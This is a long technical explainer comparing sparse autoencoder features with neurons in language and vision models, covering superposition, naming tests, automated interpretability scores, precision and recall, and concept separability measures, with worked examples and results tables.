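# Do sparse autoencoder features match human concepts better than neurons, and how far do concept edits generalise?

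## What neurons, sparse autoencoder features and concept edits are

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. If the model has a concept of anger, for example, that concept must be represented in the numbers it computes between receiving the last token and scoring the next. Interpretability researchers try to divide those numbers into parts that people can understand. They can use the network's existing parts, its neurons, or train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find other parts, which they call features.

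### The residual stream and the neurons of the MLP

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers built to one design. For each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, that runs through all the layers. This is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds two things to it: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on one position at a time. In the notation of Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, layer l computes

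h(l) = h(l−1) + att(l) + W_down n(l)

where h is the residual stream, att the output of attention, and n a list of numbers inside the MLP. To get n, the MLP multiplies what it reads by a matrix that expands it into a longer list, and applies a nonlinear function entry by entry. The matrix W_down then brings the list back to the size of the residual stream.

A neuron is one entry of n. Its value, called its activation, changes with the text. Each neuron also has its own column in W_down, which is the same for every text. The model multiplies this column by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

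"Neuron" is also used more loosely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) refers to a neuron basis for the residual stream and for the MLP's output as well, and some benchmarks call the residual stream's coordinates "neurons". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains, for word embeddings, why such coordinates should be distinguished from those inside the MLP. If any invertible matrix is applied to such a vector and its inverse is built into the weights that read it, the model computes exactly what it did before, but with completely different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything in particular. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which makes those axes special. Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis and usually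 reserve "neuron" for them.

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task. The set was about 100 times smaller with MLP activations than with MLP outputs. A study in which "neurons" do badly may have tested MLP outputs instead of activations.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A privileged basis allows each neuron to represent a single concept but doesn't guarantee it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts an earlier study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable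 patterns on average. Newer tools still have to deal with polysemanticity. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, sorts the examples that activate a neuron into clusters, such as one for contextual causation and one for prepositional usage, and explains each cluster separately.

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. They represented more than two when the features were rare, and let them overlap. Overlap does little harm if two features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can remove the small false signals it creates. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries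 over to real networks.

A layer with only two neurons shows the consequence. Take three concepts that rarely occur together: anger, taxes and Korean text. For three equally important and equally rare features the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, so let their directions stand 120 degrees apart, with the activation of neuron 1 written first and that of neuron 2 second:

- anger = (0.5, 0.87)
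- taxes = (−1, 0)
- Korean text = (0.5, −0.87)

Neuron 1 rises by 0.5 for both angry text and Korean text, and falls to −1 for taxes. (Activations can be negative in models such as Llama 3, whose MLPs multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry.) Neuron 2 rises for anger and falls for Korean. Sorting texts by neuron 1 alone would put rants next to Korean newspapers. The two neurons together can distinguish them, because anger and Korean correspond to different directions in activation space, though neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

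Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Two concepts at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in the same space are at right angles, so they are not in superposition, yet neuron 1 responds equally to both. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with nonlinear and compositional representations. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so minimising the loss favours the mixed neuron.

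Since October 2026, the premise that neurons mix unrelated concepts has been in dispute. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped propose the superposition account, now argues that most apparently mixed neurons have one central concept with related offshoots. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons.

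These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely and that several of its examples are still polysemantic. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. It gives reason to stop assuming that neurons in large models are hopeless to interpret, but its results can't yet be compared with those for SAEs.

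### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers train an SAE on activations recorded from a finished model, whose own weights stay as they are. It has two steps:

c = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

h_rec = W₂c + b₂

Here h is a vector of d numbers from the model, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list c is longer than h, with R times d entries, most of which should be zero. The vector h_rec is the SAE's reconstruction of h. Each feature consists of an entry of c, which is its activation, and the corresponding column of W₂, which is its direction. So a feature has the same form as a neuron, a varying number times a fixed vector. But h may come from different places in the model. Bricken and colleagues trained on MLP activations and Han and colleagues used SAEs for the residual stream, so a comparison between features and neurons can also be a comparison between two locations.

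The training loss, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, has two terms:

L = ‖h − h_rec‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activation, and α sets its weight. With a high α, few features are active, but the reconstruction loses information. Lowering α improves the reconstruction but makes many features active at once, so they are harder to interpret. The penalty also makes activations smaller than they should be. The TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest activations.

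An SAE for the two-neuron layer could have three features, with the three concept directions as the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂, and all biases set to zero. Each feature's activation is then the dot product of h with that feature's direction, or zero if the dot product is negative.

| Text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Anger" feature | "Taxes" feature | "Korean" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
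| Anger | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean text | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anger and taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE separates the concepts perfectly only when they appear one at a time, so the method needs concepts to be rare. When two appear together, it activates the right features at half strength. When all three do, their directions cancel, leaving no signal to detect.

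Training settles on these directions because they give a lower sparsity penalty. A dictionary of four features that point up and down the two neuron axes would rebuild every vector just as well, but it would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87 to express anger, a total of 1.37, where the concept dictionary needs 1. This comparison works only if all directions have the same length, as in Bricken and colleagues' set-up; otherwise the SAE could shrink its activations and stretch its directions to compensate. The loss rewards accurate rebuilding from few active features and has no term for human concepts, so whether people would recognise those features is a separate empirical question.

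The size of the dictionary, R times d, controls how finely the SAE can divide concepts. For the same 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the example above, a dictionary with only two features could not give each of the three concepts its own feature. With thirty, anger might split into features for angry emails, angry dialogue and so on. Arora and colleagues consider this splitting a weakness of SAEs, along with absorption, in which a broad feature does not activate on cases that a narrower one covers. They also point out that learned features can be polysemantic.

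All of this assumes that a concept is a direction, but some concepts aren't. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reports that days of the week and months of the year lie on circular loops in activation space. A single number along one line isn't enough to locate a day on its loop.

### What a concept edit is

A concept edit is a change to a model's activations or weights meant to strengthen, weaken or remove a concept in its output. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that the company put online for a day in 2024. Anthropic added the direction of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to the model's internal representation of every word, and the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). Other edits multiply the activations of chosen neurons, add a direction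 computed from example sentences, or retrain some of the weights.

Fact editing is older and narrower than concept editing. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT update a piece of knowledge, such as the city in which the model places a monument. The new answer is usually a particular word, and the edit works if the model now gives that word and its answers about other monuments stay the same. Han and colleagues argue that nobody can list a concept exhaustively as separate pieces of knowledge. Strengthening "anger", for example, should bring in fury, resentment, shouting and a different tone, perhaps in sentences that never use the word. They also suggest that neuron editing had succeeded on facts because those tasks mostly require making one target word more or less likely.

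### Three ways to correspond to a human concept

Saying that a unit (a neuron or a feature) "corresponds to" anger can mean that people can name anger after looking at examples that activate the unit, that the unit is active for all instances of anger and nothing else, or that changing the unit changes the output as more or less anger would. Bricken and colleagues ask for something close to all three. They want a description of when a feature is active that holds up on diverse data, and downstream effects consistent with that description.

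A unit can be easy to name and still activate on texts outside the named concept or miss texts that express it. People usually name a unit from the texts that activate it most, which show neither its weaker activations nor the instances it misses. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God", but that might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* raises the opposite possibility, that some neurons consistently represent a single concept but can't be named because people have no word for it.

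When a feature or neuron is active can differ from what it does to the output, because different weights determine the two. A feature's row in W₁ determines when it is active, and its column in W₂ determines what it adds to the model. A neuron likewise has separate incoming and outgoing weights. The SAE's loss also doesn't account for what later layers do with the feature's direction. For example, a neuron might be active after "in a fit of" and raise the probability of the token "anger". Strengthening it makes the model produce that word more often, but the neuron may have nothing to do with rage in any other sentence. In the earlier two-neuron layer, raising neuron 1 by one unit to make the text angrier produces the change (1, 0), which the three features decompose into half anger and half Korean text.

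This comparison comes from a 2025 claim by Han and colleagues about how editing SAE features and neurons affects a model's output. They concluded that SAE features capture concepts, because strengthening an anger feature made "anger", its synonyms and related words more likely. They argued that the neurons they edited capture text patterns, because the edit changed how likely particular words were without changing the text's meaning.

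## Checking whether people can name the concept in a neuron or feature

If SAE features capture concepts and neurons don't, people should be able to say what the texts that activate a feature have in common, and should find this harder for a neuron. Researchers have tested this with human raters and, more often, with language models. These tests only show whether a unit has a concept that a rater can recognise from examples. They don't edit anything, so they can't settle Han and colleagues' claim.

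### Why the strongest examples mislead

A sound naming test starts by running the model on a large body of text and recording how strongly the unit (a neuron or feature) activates on each token. The experimenter samples examples of both weak and strong activation and gives them to a rater who doesn't know whether the unit is a neuron or a feature. The rater writes down any pattern the examples share. The experimenter then checks that description against new texts. If the description is "anger", the unit should be active in angry texts the rater hasn't seen and inactive in calm ones. Without this check, the test proves little, because people can find some pattern in almost any handful of texts.

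A common shortcut is to show the rater only the examples with the highest activations. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on angry rants, 6 on tax forms and 4 on Korean text. In a corpus of millions of texts, the twenty strongest examples will probably all be rants, and the rater will confidently write "anger", even if most of the texts that activate the neuron are tax forms. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at the top examples.

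For their own comparison in 2023 they therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the team, Adam Jermyn, rated the units without knowing which were neurons. Both kinds of unit came from the same MLP layer of the team's one-layer model, so the comparison at least stayed in one place. Jermyn formed a reading of each unit from the whole range and scored the intervals against it, 412 intervals from 162 units. The maximum was 14 points:

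- 3 for his confidence in the reading
- 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it
- 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit makes more likely
- 3 for how specific it was

The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. For both neurons and features, the interpretations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature may point in a slightly different direction from the "right" one, which would show up mostly at low activations.

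The gap is very large, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and from a very small model. A layer with only 512 neurons may have to mix concepts much more than a layer with many thousands. Cammarata's recent audit found one main function for most neurons in far larger models, so a median of 0 probably would not hold there.

### A human experiment with images

A much larger human study used pictures instead of text. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people online for three experiments. They used 80 neurons from each of two older image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

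In every trial, the participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activate a unit and nine on the left chosen as a contrast. The participant then had to pick which of two images in the middle also strongly activates the unit. This is easy if the images on the right share an obvious pattern; otherwise the participant has to guess. Each person did 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on elements of a learned dictionary. The three experiments had 133, 130 and 129 participants who completed them and passed the checks on practice, attention and timing.

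The dictionary did not come from an SAE. Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which takes a table of activations A, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and approximates it as

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

where neither Z nor D may contain negative numbers. Each column of D is a dictionary element, a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons, and Z holds the amount of each element in each image. They preferred this to an SAE because these networks' activations are never negative, while an SAE can learn directions with negative entries that the network can't produce. They also consider SAE training too sensitive to its settings.

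They paired each neuron with an element by taking the 300 images that activated the neuron most, learning ten elements from the whole layer's activations on those images, and keeping the element that was most often the strongest. The chosen elements affected the networks' classifications about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16.

| Experiment | Network | Dictionary elements | Neurons |
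|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 78.8% ± 1.5 |
| II, semantic cues controlled | ResNet50 | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 76.2% ± 1.6 |
| III, semantic cues controlled | VGG16 | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 77.1% ± 1.6 |

The figures are shares of correct answers with 95% confidence intervals, and all three differences are statistically significant. Someone who guesses every time would get about 50%. We can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that a participant either sees the pattern and answers correctly, or misses it and guesses. If accuracy is a, people then saw the pattern in 2a − 1 of the trials. This gives 70% for dictionary elements and 52% for neurons in Experiment II, and 67% versus 58% and 63% versus 54% in the other two experiments. So people saw patterns more often in dictionary elements, but they still saw one in about half of the neuron trials and missed it in about a third of the dictionary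 trials.

Experiment II differs from Experiment I in controlling for what Colin and colleagues call a semantic confound. In Experiment I, the contrast images on the left were those that activated the unit least, and they often showed a different category of object from the images on the right. In one neuron trial, participants could find the answer by working out that the unit had nothing to do with monkeys, even though it was hard to say what the images on the right had in common, so we learn little about the neuron from a correct answer. For Experiment II, the researchers looked for contrast images with the same category labels as the images on the right, and tried broader categories when they found no match. They dropped one unit because this failed.

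With the control, the gap grew from 4.7 points to 8.9. Category cues seem to have been helping people with the neurons in particular, though the two experiments had different participants and each average moved by less than three points. Colin and colleagues also checked the trials by hand and concluded that the control had only partly worked.

The dictionary's advantage reportedly grows in deeper layers. Accuracy for dictionary elements rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.24 in VGG16, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. The contrast between dictionary elements and neurons is fairly clear for ResNet50 but weak for VGG16, where 0.24 is not far from 0.38. One correlation can be significant and the other not, even when the difference between them is not reliable.

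The comparison between networks fits the superposition account. ResNet50's dictionary elements were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, a sign of more superposition. The two networks' neurons were equally interpretable, but ResNet50's dictionary elements were more interpretable than VGG16's, so the gap between elements and neurons was larger in ResNet50.

This result does not carry over very far to SAE features in language models. Colin and colleagues used NMF to fit each small dictionary to the images for one neuron, whereas an SAE learns one large dictionary for the whole layer. Recognising a texture in nine photographs is also a different task from recognising anger in nine paragraphs. For both neurons and elements, the images on the right came from the top of the ranking, so the experiment did not test weaker activations. The experiment is good evidence that, in two vision networks,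 a combination of neurons can be easier to recognise than a single neuron.

### How an interpretability score is calculated

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to rate by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated version of the naming test in 2023, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted it for SAE features. Their procedure for one unit was:

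1. Record the unit's activations on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescale them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 with the number for each token, and ask it to describe when the unit is active.
3. Give only the description to a second model, GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five that strongly activate the unit and five random ones.
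4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The result is the unit's interpretability score. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, 0 if there is no relationship, and negative if the predictions tend to be high where the activations are low.

This invented example uses six words instead of ten fragments. GPT-4 has described a feature and a neuron as "words about anger", so the predictions are the same for both.

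| Word | Predicted | Feature | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| rage | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| furious | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| shouted | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| hurry | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| tax | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| lunch | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Score, all six words** | | **0.90** | **0.76** |
| **Score without "rage" and "furious"** | | **0.68** | **−0.20** |

The neuron responds more to "tax" than to "shouted", yet still scores 0.76 because the two strongest words dominate the correlation. Without those words, the neuron's score drops sharply, while the feature retains most of its score. The choice of test examples can therefore affect the score as much as the choice of unit.

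Real scores are usually lower than these. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, although it sounds like a sensible grammatical category. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons reached 0.8 in OpenAI's study. They add that scoring a description requires a second opaque model, so a high score may partly reflect that model's own skill at spotting patterns.

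### What the 2023 scores compared

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 SAE features per layer in small Pythia language models and compared them with several alternatives. In the early layers, the features scored much higher. By layer 4, they scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, a much older statistical method, and in the final layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives. Colin and colleagues saw the opposite trend in vision networks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features may be more complex, and that many are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the procedure does not include in what it gives GPT-4.

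The main comparison was between SAE features from the residual stream and the stream's own coordinates (the "default basis"), not MLP neurons. The SAE features were more interpretable than the coordinates, which were no more interpretable than random directions, as one would expect without a privileged basis. An appendix reports mixed results for the MLP, where many features were more interpretable than the neurons but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to score.

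The same appendix reports residual-stream scoring with random fragments only. All scores fell, but the features stayed ahead. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly every random fragment, so a small sample may not contain a single strong activation. This limits the random-only test, although it looks like the fairer one.

Bricken and colleagues tried to sample more evenly. They showed Claude 49 examples of each unit, drawn from every level of activation and from random text. Some examples contained the unit's top tokens in other contexts, so that a description such as "the word 'the'" would fail if the feature was for "the" in mathematical writing. Claude then predicted activations on 60 new examples. Features scored significantly better than MLP neurons, but many feature scores dropped close to zero when the team weighted the examples by how often they occur in ordinary text. Nearly all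 the weight then went to random text, where on average 88% of a feature's activations are zero, against 54% for a neuron. A few false alarms sharply lowered the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude to predict from the same descriptions which tokens a unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a useful check on naming because a description based largely on what activates a unit also had to predict the unit's effects. The case was an easy one, though, because in a one-layer model nothing comes between the MLP and the output.

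### Newer scores for neurons and features

Predicting a number for every token is expensive, and newer scores usually ask for a yes or no. In "detection", a language model reads the description and decides which examples contain tokens that activate the unit. In "fuzzing", the examples have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, uses a similar test, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as

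score = (number of correct predictions) / M

for M text sequences that the model did not see when it wrote the description. A unit no longer gets credit for being strongly active on the clearest cases and weakly active on borderline ones, and a score of 0.8 here has nothing to do with a correlation of 0.8.

Learned features still scored higher than neurons on measures of this kind in 2025, according to work cited in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). The paper's own comparison, from October 2026, somewhat qualifies that finding. It compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output from its input through a sparse layer of features, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations.

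They changed how they treated neurons in two ways. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, since the two can have different meanings. They also kept only the few dozen strongest activations in a layer for each token, as a sparse dictionary does. They then ran an automated test of how well examples that activate a unit can be told apart from other examples. In a middle-to-late layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range. When the examples came from the whole range, neurons scored noticeably lower than features.

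The warning about top examples therefore still holds for a modern model. A study that samples only the strongest activations may miss an advantage of features over neurons. A neuron's strongest activations often have one clear meaning, so a method that uses only those could also treat the neuron as if it had no other meanings.

Features and neurons also overlap much more than the usual contrast between them suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both its input and output directions nearly match those of one MLP neuron. Such features are a minority of the dictionary, but across 13 transcoders they account for around half of all feature activations in late layers. Naming the concept in a neuron feature amounts to naming the concept in the matching neuron, or at least in its stronger activations, since the feature fires about a third as often.

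Other features are easy to name and have no counterpart among the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for a unit to represent each. For 75.6% of them, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to 0% for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", they found that three polysemantic neurons were involved, while the transcoder had features specifically for red, each combining two to four neurons. They are unsure whether the model itself represents such concepts this way or the transcoder assembled them. They did no systematic human rating and tested base models on mostly English text.

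Neurons may do even better in models designed to be interpretable. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports a validation accuracy of 75% for machine-written descriptions of neurons in a transformer trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes its neurons unusually easy to interpret. In ordinary models, Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons can explain a computation as sparsely as SAE features do, but a sparse explanation can still be made up of units that nobody can name.

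### Good scores from random networks

Relying on any of these scores means assuming that a unit with a good description reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They made three kinds of random network from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model.

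Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers of each network and sampled 100 features per SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and took the fuzzing test. For Pythia-6.9B, the random networks' results overlapped with the trained network's. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. As a control, they ran the trained model but fed it fresh noise for every token, so that "anger" was represented by a different vector each time it appeared. The score fell to near chance.

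SAE features from a random network may be easy to describe because the network still receives the same vector every time "anger" appears, and some trace of that vector survives in its later layers. An SAE can learn a feature for the token from this trace, and the description "the word 'anger'" then predicts the feature's activations very well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to be active on just one or a few tokens. They also suggest that random layers may make activations sparser than the input, which would give an SAE more to find, and their experiments with toy networks lend this some support.

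Bricken and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2023. Heap and colleagues cite that study as finding that automated scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, but its appendix reports that the random model's features had the higher median score. Many of these were single-token features, which are easy to describe. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the random model's scored about as well as polysemantic neurons. Jermyn's human rating also favoured the trained model, partly because its rubric rewards sensible effects on the output, and a random network's effects make no sense.

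If a large share of SAE features stand for single tokens, features could score higher on average than neurons simply because the dictionary contains many word detectors. Bricken and colleagues' breakdown suggests that word detectors don't fully explain the higher score, at least in their small model, since the trained model's other features scored higher than the random model's, which scored about the same as neurons. Heap and colleagues did not score neurons. They say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that an average score doesn't reveal the difference. Similar checks are spreading to other measures. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which deals with vision models, found one metric that rated an untrained SAE above the trained ones.

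A good interpretability score shows that a short description predicts when a unit is active, at least on the kind of examples in the test, but not that the description names a concept. A feature that detects the token "anger" can score as well as one that detects anger in all its forms, or better, because it is easier to describe. The score can therefore miss the distinction that Han and colleagues draw between capturing a concept and capturing a text pattern.

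Heap and colleagues propose using entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The entropy is low for a feature that responds to one word and higher for one that responds to several, such as "fury", "resentment" and "shouting". It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. However, it was also high in the control with fresh noise for every token, where the features meant nothing. High entropy can come from a broad concept or from unrelated tokens, so someone still has to check which tokens activate the feature.

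## Checking whether a unit fires for the whole concept and nothing else

To check whether a unit fires for anger, people first label which texts express it. Precision is then the share of texts activating the unit that express anger, and recall is the share of all angry texts that activate the unit. Naming tests start from texts that activate the unit, so they mostly measure precision.

### A precise feature that misses most of its concept

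Suppose 500 of 10,000 sentences are angry. An SAE feature and a neuron produce these counts:

| | Feature | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that activate it | 100 | 2,000 |
| Angry sentences among them | 95 | 400 |
| Precision | 95% | 20% |
| Recall | 19% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The label "anger" fits 95 of the 100 sentences the feature fires on. But the feature doesn't fire on another 405 angry sentences, so switching it off can't change how the model handles those. The neuron fires on most of the angry sentences, but also on 1,600 calm ones. Both have the same F1, a common summary of precision P and recall R equal to 2PR/(P + R), so precision and recall are worth reporting separately.

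Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. With 500 angry and only 500 calm sentences, the same neuron would fire on 400 of the angry ones and about 84 of the calm ones, so its precision would rise to 83% while its recall stayed at 80%. A benchmark with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can therefore make a unit look far more selective than it is in ordinary text. Both scores also depend on the cut-off above which a unit counts as active. An SAE feature is usually at exactly zero, which gives a natural definition of "inactive", but a neuron rarely is, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for it.

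### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a feature. They define three levels of agreement:

- **Detection:** the feature is active on every example of the concept, whatever else activates it. This is perfect recall.
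- **Separation:** the feature is also inactive on everything else in the data. This is perfect recall and perfect precision.
- **Approximation:** the match also holds outside the data, across the whole space of possible activations, up to some permitted error.

A feature that separates anger from everything else in a collection of English news could still fail at approximation by firing on recipes, which the collection doesn't contain.

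Zhang and colleagues also apply the definitions to combinations of features, counting a combination as active only when all its features are active. A single feature of a standard ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can separate a concept only if all the concept's examples fit on that side and everything else fits on the other. A concept surrounded by others needs several boundaries. In a two-dimensional test with such a concept, the best single feature reached an F1 of 0.405 and a combination of seven reached 0.887. The gain was much smaller for sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, represented by vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, where combining three features raised F1 from 0.541 to 0.590.

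Requiring more features to be active at once can only reduce the number of inputs that match, so it may improve precision but cannot improve recall. In very sparse SAEs, requiring more features usually lowered F1 because each feature covered a different part of the concept.

### Do features separate labelled concepts better than coordinates?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison on labelled text. The units it calls neurons are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer, which has no privileged basis. If SAE features match concepts better than these coordinates do, that doesn't show they also beat the MLP neurons that Han and colleagues edited.

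Fereidouni and colleagues compare the full range of a unit's activations instead of asking only whether it is active. A unit might respond to both anger and joy, but with values around 2 for joy and around 8 for anger, so that its value still tells them apart. For a unit and k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of its activations on texts with concept i, and M the average of the k distributions. The score is the normalised Jensen–Shannon distance:

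D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

H is entropy in bits, which measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if all the distributions are the same, because M is then no more spread out than they are, and 1 if they never overlap. A layer's separability score is the average of D over its units.

For example, the two concepts could be anger and calm, with each activation recorded only as high or low. If a feature is high on 90% of angry texts and 10% of calm ones, it is high half the time when averaged over the two concepts, so H(M) is 1 bit. The distribution for each concept has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so D = √(1 − 0.47) = 0.73. If a unit is high on 60% of angry texts and 40% of calm ones, each entropy is 0.97 bits and D is only 0.17.

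With more than two concepts, the formula gives a perfect detector of one concept less than full marks. In a set of four news topics, a feature that fires on every sports story and nothing else would score only 0.64, since it can't distinguish the other three topics from each other. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this by setting D to 1 whenever a unit's activations all belong to one concept. But then a feature that fires on 19% of angry texts and no calm ones also scores 1, whereas the formula would give it 0.32 if not firing counted as an activation value. So the score measures a form of separation among the labels in the dataset, and a feature can score perfectly while missing most examples of its concept.

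The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with publicly available SAEs for both. The five datasets have labels for parts of speech (4 classes), named entities (7), news topics (4), emotions (6) and DBpedia subject categories (14).

| Units (average number active) | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | DBpedia | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
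| Gemma coordinates | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16k features (285) | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16k features (116) | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65k features (197) | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| 65k features (93) | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek coordinates | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek features | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

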